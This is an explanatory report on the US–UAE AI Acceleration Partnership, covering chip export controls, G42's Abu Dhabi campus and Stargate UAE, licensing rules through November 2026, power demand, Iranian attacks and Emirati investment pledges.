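# The US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership: chips, the Abu Dhabi AI campus and security terms

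## What the United States and the UAE agreed in May 2025, and what led to it

The US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership is a framework agreement on artificial intelligence that the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, during a visit by President Donald Trump. The UAE gets access to advanced American AI chips, and American companies help it run a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In return, the UAE invests in the United States, including in data centres, and commits to keeping American technology from leaking to other countries, especially China. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building the campus. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser.

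### Why the chips are Washington's to give

Most of the chips are Nvidia designs made in Taiwan, but a buyer in Abu Dhabi has still needed the US government's permission to get them. This is because of US export controls, which require government permission before certain goods, software or technology go to a foreign country or person. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on AI chips. It permits a specified export to a specified recipient by issuing a licence. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the controls cover re-export from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country, as well as the first shipment. They also apply to chips made abroad if the makers used certain American technology or equipment, which in practice covers every leading AI chip.

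BIS sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's A100 chip, from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 times 16, or 4,992. That is just above the main threshold of 4,800 that BIS set in October 2023. Nvidia's later flagship chips are far above it.

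China came under these controls in 2022. In November 2023, BIS extended the licence requirement to the UAE and many other countries, partly to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through them. The same change required a licence to supply subsidiaries of firms based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China, wherever the subsidiary is. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this requirement still applies. These rules are meant to prevent diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a person, place or use that the exporting government has not allowed. Licences help BIS do this because it can attach conditions on who may use the chips and how.

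### From fighter jets to a cloud contract

The United States and the UAE had already failed once to agree on terms for sensitive American technology. On 20 January 2021, in the last hours of Trump's first term, the UAE signed letters of acceptance for up to 50 F-35 fighters and 18 Reaper drones. The Biden administration paused the sale for review, partly over the UAE's ties with China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2026). Much of the dispute was about equipment that the Chinese company Huawei had supplied for Emirati 5G networks. American officials wanted it removed because they feared it could help China gather intelligence on the aircraft. The Emiratis objected to the cost and to American restrictions on how they could use the jets. They withdrew their letters later in 2021, and on-and-off talks since then have produced no sale.

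Washington had in effect asked a whole country to change its telecoms supplier. Three years later, it made much more progress with a narrower demand aimed at one company.

In April 2024 Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion and took a seat on its board. G42, which had past ties to Huawei and other Chinese firms, agreed to run its applications on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The companies did not publish the contract that sets the security terms, but *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) pieces together its outline from public sources. Both governments had a say in drafting the contract, which is called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, but the only parties are Microsoft and G42. The companies agreed to follow American export law, raise their security standards and guard against diversion. A joint compliance committee is meant to meet every quarter, and Microsoft can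 seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts. According to Microsoft, G42 would also check its customers' identities to exclude Chinese entities. G42 went beyond these terms on its own initiative by removing Huawei equipment and selling its stakes in Chinese technology companies.

In July 2024 two Republican committee chairs, Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, were still concerned and asked the White House for an intelligence assessment before the deal's second phase, in which Microsoft would transfer restricted chips and model weights (The Japan Times, 2024). Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. In September the US government approved the export of advanced chips to a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE, with limits on access and use. The two governments also signed a memorandum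 on AI that month, after talks between Sheikh Tahnoon and his American counterpart, Jake Sullivan (Al Khawaldeh, 2024, *UAE-US cooperation MoU ushers in a new era*).

As a result, the Emirati company G42 owns the data centre, and Microsoft runs the cloud in it under the conditions of the licence. Chavez reads the safeguards as covering only this Microsoft-run cloud. G42 projects that use other companies' technology appear to fall outside the agreement, as do some that use Microsoft's technology but are not operated by Microsoft. That limit matters for the 2025 campus, which is far bigger and involves many more companies.

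### The rule that would have capped the UAE

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to replace such one-off bargains with a worldwide system, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have divided countries into three tiers. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts 18 allies exempt from the restrictions and about 120 countries under caps, with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea shut out. The UAE was in the middle tier, where the basic cap for each country for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million units of total processing performance, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Approved American cloud companies could have brought in more under a separate authorisation.

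The case for such caps rested on where companies prefer to build. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that cloud companies have an incentive to build where power is cheap, obstacles are few and governments offer money, and that those places are not always aligned with the United States or easy to insulate from Beijing. The UAE closely fits this description.

Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, including its caps, on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the Trump administration said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would withdraw the rule and had told officials not to enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule burdened American companies and harmed diplomatic relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to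 "second-tier status". Trump announced the new partnership in Abu Dhabi on 15 May, the original compliance date.

The press release could not itself repeal the regulation, and BIS did not repeal most of it until November 2026. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the head of GAO to determine whether the announcement was legally a "rule", which would make it subject to review by Congress. For the UAE, it mattered more in practice that the older licence requirement of 2023 remained in force. The 13 May decision removed a cap that was about to take effect, but it authorised no shipments. Exporters still needed licences for the UAE until July 2026, when a BIS rule exempted shipments to named recipients there.

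### What Abu Dhabi brought to the table

The UAE's interest in AI predates the chip controls. It appointed a minister for AI and published a national AI strategy in 2017, and founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in 2019.

Sheikh Tahnoon, a brother of the UAE's president, now oversees much of the effort. He is national security adviser and deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, and he chairs the emirate's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. He also chairs G42 and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company for AI. The Algemeiner's *Trump Announces $200 Billion in Deals During UAE Visit, AI Agreement Signed* reports that he chairs two of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds as well. An American negotiator can therefore get security assurances, a building programme and investment money from one man. The drawback is that when the Emirati government promises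 to supervise G42, Tahnoon is in charge of both the supervisor and the company.

The UAE has only 10 million people, but it has the money and energy to host five gigawatts of computing. Its sovereign funds manage more than $3.1 trillion, according to the Congressional Research Service, and it has gas, sunlight and a nuclear plant. Electricity is the main input for running a data centre, so hosting one is a way to earn money from energy without shipping oil. The customers would mostly be in other countries. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 km of the UAE, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), which is close enough for services that need a quick response. Those customers would have remote access, using the chips over a network without ever holding them, so knowing who rents the computing power is as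 important as knowing where the chips are.

### The published text, clause by clause

The published framework is four paragraphs long. The U.S. Department of Commerce and the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs both published it under the title *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, with the same wording, and the Emirati version is dated 16 May 2025. Commerce's announcement of the campus, from the day before, is longer and more detailed, but it is a press release about the deal.

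In the opening paragraph, the two governments agree to establish the partnership, cooperate on critical technologies and protect them, "based on a set of joint commitments". None of the four paragraphs lists those commitments.

The United States "will facilitate deeper technology cooperation", including the launch of a one-gigawatt data centre within a planned five-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. (Builders measure data centres by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor.) The stated purpose is to serve regional demand "while meeting robust US security standards". The text doesn't name those standards or give a completion date for either stage. Its four paragraphs also don't contain the word "chip", so any American commitment to supply the chips the data centre needs has to be inferred.

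This account of who will build and run the campus comes only from the press release of 15 May. G42 will build the ten-square-mile campus, and several American companies will operate it "in partnership" with G42. In the same release, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, made the stronger claim that American companies "will operate the data centers". Shared operation and American operation are different safeguards, as the Microsoft enclave shows.

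The computing power is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", and the two countries are to strengthen checks on customers' identities. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The release does not specify who approves the providers. A few days later, Lutnick wrote on X that the operators and cloud providers would need the US government's approval, and gave Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud arm as examples (quoted in The National, 2025). It remained unclear whether an Emirati company such as Core42, G42's cloud subsidiary, could also win approval.

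**Investment.** Under the third paragraph, the two governments "will work together to make more efficient" the process by which Emirati funds invest in the United States. That benefits the UAE, whose purchases of American technology companies can face national security screening. According to the Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report, the UAE had long lobbied for faster screening, and the US Treasury had announced a fast-track pilot on 8 May, a week before the deal. The paragraph mentions the UAE's "investment program in digital infrastructure in the US" but gives no figure and makes no promise to invest.

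The two sides were to set up a working group within 30 days, by mid-June 2025, "to implement, monitor and assess progress". Its first interagency meeting took place on 26 March 2026, more than nine months after that deadline, according to the State Department's account, which UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership* reprints. Officials may have worked together less formally before then.

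### What rests on officials' word and press reports

No fuller text of the agreement appears to have become public by early December 2026. One probably exists, because officials on both sides have described terms that are not in the four published paragraphs.

The most important terms appear in a fact sheet that the White House published as *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), which records that the two countries "signed an AI agreement". Under it, the UAE is to invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". If G42 completes all five gigawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus, the UAE should therefore back at least five gigawatts in the United States, but the White House gave no deadline and did not explain how the match would be measured. The UAE also agreed to bring its national security regulations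 closer to America's, with "strong protections" against diversion. The fact sheet links these commitments to a $1.4 trillion investment pledge that the UAE had already made in March, two months before the deal.

The fullest early description of the security terms is an Emirati ambassador's summary of how they should work. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025) wrote on 28 May that approved Emirati organisations would hold American technology inside a "Regulated Technology Environment", with physical and cybersecurity rules, regular audits, third-party checks and oversight from both governments. In October, Chavez found that the detailed security conditions and the means of enforcing them were still unsettled. Stargate UAE, the planned one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank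 as part of the campus, had no equivalent of the contract that binds Microsoft and G42.

*UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report published by KSL, cited unnamed sources for a figure of up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. It noted that the White House and Commerce statements did not mention wider access to chips. The State Department was more direct in its account of the March 2026 meeting, which called the American commitments under the agreement "ironclad" and included among them "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance". The account did not give a quantity or explain what the UAE would have to demonstrate, or to whom.

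## How to tell whether an AI chip may be shipped to the UAE

Since 10 July 2026, exporters have been able to send advanced AI chips to the UAE without a licence if the organisation receiving them and everyone who will use them are on a BIS list of approved recipients. Exporters should assume that they need a licence to send chips to anyone else in the country. This arrangement came almost fourteen months after the two governments' May 2025 announcement, and until then the US government licensed exports individually.

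### From a reported 500,000 chips to 35,000

Unnamed sources told Reuters that a draft of the deal would give G42 a fifth of the chips, or 100,000 of up to 500,000 a year. The rest would go to American companies with data centres in the UAE, such as Microsoft and Oracle.

Licences came slowly and covered much smaller numbers of chips. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that the Commerce Department had issued it new licences in September, four months after the deal, for the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Microsoft had already brought in the equivalent of 21,500 A100s under licences from the Biden administration.

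G42 waited until 19 November, when Commerce authorised sales to it and to Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, "both companies are receiving approvals" to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced product. News reports differed on whether this meant 35,000 each or 35,000 between them. Business Recorder's *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025) gave the number as if it were a joint total. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) and Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) both reported 35,000 each, and Bloomberg attributed the figure to the department. Commerce's sentence also reads more naturally as 35,000 each, since it refers to approvals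 in the plural and sets no joint total. On that reading, G42 could buy up to 35,000, about a third of what Reuters had reported it would get every year.

Commerce made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Pietsch adds that BIS was still "engaging" with the companies about those requirements when Commerce announced the sales.

In November 2025 the Saudi and Emirati companies received approval for the same quantity of chips on the same stated conditions. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the approvals as a regulatory precedent for American dealings on AI. But the July 2026 rule exempts recipients only in the UAE. Saudi Arabia is still in a group of countries for which BIS requires chip licences, so Humain has no equivalent exemption.

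Commerce presented both approvals as part of a wider policy, the AI Action Plan of July 2025. On the day the plan came out, President Trump signed an executive order creating a programme to export American AI in complete packages. Groups of companies propose a bundle of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications for a foreign market, and the government can help to finance and promote the bundles it selects. The aim is to have other countries build on American technology before they build on China's. Packages in the programme are still subject to export controls. The July 2026 rule doesn't depend on the programme, so an exporter to the UAE has to pass the same test whether or not it takes part.

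### Is the chip controlled?

BIS set out most of that test in its July 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the rule also loosened controls on military equipment, commercial satellites and spacecraft, as the UAE was becoming more important to American strategy on Iran.

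The exporter first checks the product's classification. BIS puts the strongest data-centre chips, including all those that reach the 4,800 TPP threshold, in class 3A090.a. Somewhat weaker data-centre chips are in class 3A090.b, and servers containing either kind have matching labels. The July 2026 rule kept a licence requirement for both classes, with the same exemption for approved recipients.

The legal basis of that requirement has since become less clear for the strongest chips. The July rule moved the UAE into country group A:5, whose members can normally receive AI chips without a licence, so BIS had to preserve the requirement by other means. It named the UAE in the regulation itself for the weaker class of chips but, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains, only in the rule's explanatory preamble for the stronger class. The preamble relied on a worldwide licence requirement that the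 AI Diffusion Rule had introduced and that was still in the regulations.

BIS repealed that worldwide requirement on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the destinations that need licences under the new text as country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The UAE has been in none of those groups since July. If that list were complete, unapproved Emirati buyers would need a licence for weaker chips but not for the best ones, which BIS is very unlikely to have intended. The official summary of the November rule describes the five-country requirement as "in addition to the current license requirements". An exporter should assume that the UAE requirement still stands for both weaker and top chips, and should get BIS to confirm that no licence is needed before shipping a top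 chip to an unapproved buyer without one.

### Are the recipient and every end user approved?

The exemption applies only if "the ultimate consignee and all end users" are approved. The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that finally receives the goods, and an end user is one that receives and uses them. Shipping agents and other middlemen don't have to be on the list. These are the approved recipients that BIS named in July 2026:

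| Approved recipient | Extent of the approval |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces | Excludes state-owned companies, and agencies' contractors and grantees |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts; names no other G42 subsidiary |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Includes their subsidiaries |

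Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to check that each party is approved for the specific authorisation they are using, because the list covers two kinds of approval. Government agencies and the eight American companies can receive AI chips and many other sensitive goods, such as thermal cameras for guarding a data centre. G42 and Core42 are approved only for the chips.

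The July rule doesn't specify whether someone who rents computing power is an "end user". BIS issued an opinion in 2009, and reaffirmed it in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud is not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On that view, a customer who logs in to Core42's cloud never receives a chip and probably doesn't need to be on the rule's list. A company that installs and runs its own servers in a G42 building is more likely to count as an end user.

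The rule sets no limit on how many chips an approved recipient can get. While its approval lasts, G42 is no longer limited to the 35,000 chips authorised in 2025. The rule also sets no security standards for the chips, such as the audits and physical protections that the Emirati ambassador described in May 2025. G42 may still have such duties under earlier licences or unpublished agreements, but an exempt shipment has no licence that BIS could attach them to. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argues that the change will strengthen AI security and has called some of the commentary on it inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

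### If someone is not approved, who decides?

If a company is not on the approved list, the exporter can apply for a licence for a particular shipment, or the company can ask BIS to add it to the list. Adding a company is the bigger decision because it can allow any number of later shipments, but fewer departments have a formal role in it.

| | Ordinary licence | Place on the approved list |
|---|---|---|
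| What it allows | A specified export to a specified recipient | Repeated shipments with no set quantity |
| Who takes part | Commerce, with State, Defense and Energy entitled to review | The commerce secretary, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser |
| Time limit | Up to 90 days, after which an unresolved case goes to the president | 30 days, plus 5 to notify the company |

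Under a 1995 executive order, a department that disagrees with Commerce about an ordinary licence can take its objection to a series of interagency committees. The July rule gives the Defense and Energy departments no such right over the approved list, although the commerce secretary could still ask for their opinion. BIS assesses each request against American national security and foreign policy interests, and considers the company's record and ability to comply.

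### What can still block a shipment to an approved recipient?

Approval removes only the licence requirement for the UAE as a destination. Part 744 of the export regulations contains separate controls based on who will use a product and what for. The July rule lifted some of the missile-related controls for the UAE, but the law firm Covington points to two others that still apply to AI chips. The first, introduced in 2023, requires a licence to supply companies that are based in China or have a Chinese parent, wherever they operate. The second applies if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the chips will be used to train an AI model for a Chinese company and that the model is intended for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

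Until November 2026, these controls stopped a Chinese company from receiving the chips in Abu Dhabi without a licence, but generally let it rent them there for ordinary commercial work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed this large gap on 19 November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China.

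A volume is significant if it exceeds a total of 12,000,000 TPP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which makes the conversion simple:

- TPP of one H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824
- Chips at the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

The control begins at about 760 H100s, or fewer of any faster chip. With cooling and other equipment, 760 H100s draw about one megawatt, a thousandth of the planned capacity of Stargate UAE. BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work among them.

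The control also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. The owner or operator must then get the licence, even if it had no part in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case. It made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which pick products or posts for users of shopping sites and social media.

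The November rule applies in the UAE, although its official summary doesn't mention the country. BIS put the new control in part 744, and the July rule doesn't exempt those on the approved list from part 744. The control therefore covers G42, Core42, the Emirati government and the eight American companies. Each can still receive chips without a licence if they are for its own use or for customers from most countries. But it needs a licence to rent the equivalent of 1,000 H100s or more from a data centre in the UAE to a Chinese AI developer. Below that threshold, only the older restrictions on military and weapons uses apply.

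### Has the approval lapsed?

The approvals for the government agencies and the American companies have no end date. G42's and Core42's end automatically on 6 April 2027 "absent subsequent notice by BIS". BIS says in the preamble that if the two firms "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply for approval like anyone else.

BIS doesn't define "U.S. companies" in the rule. The term could depend on where a firm is incorporated, where it is headquartered or who owns it, and the answer matters a great deal for a group whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. The clause that ends the approvals doesn't mention nationality, so even if both firms had become American by April, they would be wise to get a notice from BIS confirming that their approval continues.

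In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). A minority sale would leave control in Abu Dhabi, and nothing in the rule indicates that such a sale would be enough.

### Four shipments through the test

Suppose that in December 2026 Nvidia's supplier sends GB300 servers to a G42 data hall in Abu Dhabi where OpenAI will be the only user. The chips are controlled, but the shipment needs no licence because G42 and OpenAI are both approved. It would need one if the supplier knew that the same data centre would also rent more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies. The November control depends on the data centre as a whole, so one such tenant could hold up the chips meant for OpenAI. If the consignee were a G42 subsidiary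 that the list does not name, such as the data-centre company Khazna, the supplier could not assume that G42's approval covered it.

A state-owned oil company that wants the same servers for its own data centre does not qualify, because the approval covering government agencies excludes state-owned corporations. Its supplier needs a licence, or the company can apply to join the list. Meanwhile, it can probably rent computing power from Microsoft or Core42 without approval, because BIS does not consider cloud access an export.

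MGX is not on the list either, so it needs a licence to receive chips. But BIS wrote in the July rule that it "intends to favorably review" applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers. No other company gets this treatment in the rule. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that it drew criticism because MGX had used a digital currency from a Trump family company for a $2 billion investment. Other departments can still object to an application, and BIS can set conditions. MGX may not need a licence if it only provides the money, because the test depends on who receives and uses the chips. It could therefore apparently pay, without a licence, for servers that go to OpenAI.

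The last case is a shipment to G42 on 7 April 2027. If BIS has not extended the approval or granted a new one, the supplier needs a licence, even if the chips are for a data hall that G42 was filling without one the day before. G42 can keep the chips it already has, because the rule does not require it to return them. OpenAI's own approval would continue, so its suppliers might still be able to ship without a licence to an OpenAI subsidiary that rents space from G42, but only if G42 did not use the chips itself.

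## How to check the campus and the investments against what was promised

As of early December 2026, G42 and its partners do not appear to have announced that any part of the Abu Dhabi campus is running. Emirati funds have invested in American technology and energy, but neither government seems to have published accounts that would let an outsider compare those investments with the pledges.

### Who is building what

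The five-gigawatt campus is meant to include a science park and run on nuclear, solar and gas power, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt, and its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025) reported that the partners had not finalised anything beyond those 200 megawatts. In October 2025 G42 expected to finish the full gigawatt in three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that month that G42 was in advanced talks with other American companies, including Google, Microsoft and AMD.

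G42 is building Stargate UAE through its subsidiary Khazna and paying for the buildings. OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to the partners' joint release, SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE*. Nvidia supplies the GB300 systems, and Cisco supplies the network and some of its security. The release does not make clear who will own the chips, which cost far more than the buildings. The research group Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own them and OpenAI will use them. If so, later deliveries depend on G42's approval to receive chips without a licence, and that approval ends in April 2027 unless BIS acts.

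### Is the first 200 megawatts running?

The campus's first 200 megawatts are probably not running yet. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, said this phase would be "in place and ready" in the third quarter of 2026. More than 5,000 people were then working on the site, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). By June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi this year* (2026) reported only that it would open before the end of the year. The third quarter ended without an announced opening, and on 26 October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the 200 megawatts as expected in 2026, without a more specific date. The builders have therefore missed Al Mubarak's target, but the original deadline is 31 December.

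Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a directory entry updated on 23 November, puts current capacity at zero and projects 200 megawatts for December. The zero may be out of date, because the newest satellite image in the entry is a year old. That image showed two partly built halls and no clear sign of work on others. Epoch AI based its December estimate on a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which was more than a year late. In November 2025 the Abu Dhabi halls were three to six months behind the Ajman building but were going up faster. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt in January 2028, some months earlier than G42 forecasts.

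The best evidence that the first phase is operating would be a statement from OpenAI or Oracle that customers are using the site, with the number of chips installed. An announcement that the phase is "ready" would not prove this, because a hall can have power and cooling without chips, or chips without customers. New satellite images could show that the cooling plant and electrical equipment are finished, but not what is inside the halls.

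### How many chips would fill it

The analyst firm TrendForce estimates that a GB300 system with 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, according to Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025). The server maker Lenovo gives cooling figures for its version that add up to 136 kilowatts, so the estimate is about right. On TrendForce's number, 200 megawatts can run 200,000 ÷ 140 ≈ 1,429 systems, or about 103,000 chips. The same calculation for the later stages shows how small the 35,000 chips that Commerce authorised for G42 in November 2025 are beside the plan:

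| Power for computing | GB300 chips it can run | Share that 35,000 chips would fill |
|---|---|---|
| 200 megawatts | about 103,000 | 34% |
| 1 gigawatt (Stargate UAE) | about 514,000 | 7% |
| 5 gigawatts (whole campus) | about 2.6 million | 1.4% |

This assumes that all the power goes to the computing systems. If the 200 megawatts must also cover cooling and other overheads of 18%, the first phase would hold about 87,000 chips, and 35,000 chips would fill 40% of it.

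The chips authorised in 2025 therefore could not have filled even the first phase. G42's reported share of the draft deal, 100,000 chips a year, would have filled it almost exactly, and the full reported maximum of 500,000 a year would nearly have filled Stargate UAE. The July 2026 rule removed the quantity limit for approved recipients, so the pace now depends on money, construction and Nvidia's deliveries.

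Chip counts for the later stages are only a measure of size, because the operators will probably install newer models. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt to provide as much computing as 2 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips, which is about eight times the 253,000 for the first 200 megawatts, using five times the power.

### Where the electricity would come from

A vendor's press release from November 2026, *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (IT Business Net, 2026), calculates annual consumption. The arithmetic for full-time running is easy to check. With the same 18% overhead, one gigawatt of computing needs 1.18 gigawatts from the grid, or about 10.3 terawatt-hours over the 8,760 hours of a year. Five gigawatts would need 51.7 terawatt-hours, or 30% of the UAE's 2025 electricity demand of 173 terawatt-hours. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026)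 puts the full campus at a quarter of current demand, which is what five gigawatts would use without overhead.

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie, quoted in the release, estimated that all the UAE's data centres used about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025 and would use just over 6 in 2030. Stargate UAE alone would exceed the 2030 figure if it ran at 60% of capacity. According to the release, Wood Mackenzie based its forecast on ordinary rented data-centre space, so it doesn't predict that the campus will fail. But planners can't treat the campus as part of normal growth, because it needs several gigawatts of extra supply, including enough to run the chips at night when the solar farms produce nothing. New gas plants, grid connections and batteries dedicated to the campus would be good early evidence that the stages after Stargate UAE are going ahead.

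### What the war with Iran changed

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Six months later, Amazon's status page still listed disruption to its cloud services in the region, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

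In April, Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran targeted during the war. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the companies took measures to protect workers at the height of the fighting and kept building.

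The plan for the rest of the campus has probably changed. Reuters reported on 11 September that the UAE was revising the project, citing six people familiar with the matter. Four of them said it would now likely become a network of data centres across the country. The first phase would go ahead at its current site, with some added protection from air attack. For the rest, officials were considering underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. Missile and drone interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling were also under discussion.

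G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that it continuously reviews the project's specifics for security and resilience. This reply does not contradict the Reuters account. Reuters could not determine how close the UAE was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and timetable.

A five-gigawatt campus would put about $190 billion of buildings and equipment on one site next to a military target, at Epoch AI's estimate of $37.9 billion per gigawatt. Spreading the campus across several sites limits what a single strike can destroy, but it also means more sites to guard and inspect and more connections to the grid. The mountains are mostly in the northern emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, while the cluster promised in the published framework is in Abu Dhabi. Anyone checking that promise will need to know whether the two governments count sites outside Abu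 Dhabi toward it, and whether the security terms apply there.

The case for building in the Gulf rested on cheap energy, quick construction, Emirati money and closeness to customers. Air defence and spare equipment reduce the savings, and they don't protect an operator from months of disruption like Amazon's. These problems matter less for services to people in the region, who need computing nearby for fast responses. Training a large model works best with very many chips close together, which makes them a good target, and the developer could do it almost anywhere with enough power. The war therefore weakens the argument for training American companies' most advanced models in Abu Dhabi more than the argument for serving Gulf customers from there.

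### What the UAE has to spend in America

The UAE's March 2025 pledge of $1.4 trillion over ten years covers energy and manufacturing as well as AI. It averages $140 billion a year, and the total equals about 45% of the assets the country's sovereign funds manage.

The May 2025 promise to match Emirati data centres with American ones is easier to check because it concerns physical capacity. If Epoch AI's cost estimates for Stargate UAE also hold for American sites, matching the first 200 megawatts would cost about $7.6 billion, and matching all five gigawatts about $190 billion. Even the larger sum is 14% of the $1.4 trillion. Until the campus has working capacity, the UAE could argue that it has nothing to match.

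The White House wording also allows generous counting, because it covers data centres the UAE finances as well as those it builds. If an Emirati fund pays a fifth of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre in Texas, the UAE could count the full gigawatt, but a fair count would credit it with 200 megawatts.

Four commitments illustrate how differently Emirati money can enter the United States:

| Commitment | Amount | What the money does |
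|---|---|---|
| Stargate's American data centres | No official figure for the Emirati share | Can build new AI capacity |
| Purchase of Aligned Data Centers, agreed in October 2025 | About $40 billion from all buyers, including debt | Mostly buys existing sites and plans |
| Masdar's solar and battery project, completed in November 2026 | $950 million | Adds power supply, but no AI data centre |
| OpenAI funding round, under discussion in November 2026 | $20–30 billion from all investors | Buys shares in OpenAI |

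The Stargate investment most closely matches what the UAE promised. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the Abu Dhabi cluster and Emirati investment in American Stargate sites as two halves of one partnership, but doesn't give an amount for either. MGX was one of Stargate's first investors when OpenAI launched it in January 2025, four months before the deal, so only money that MGX added after the deal in May could be a result of the partnership.

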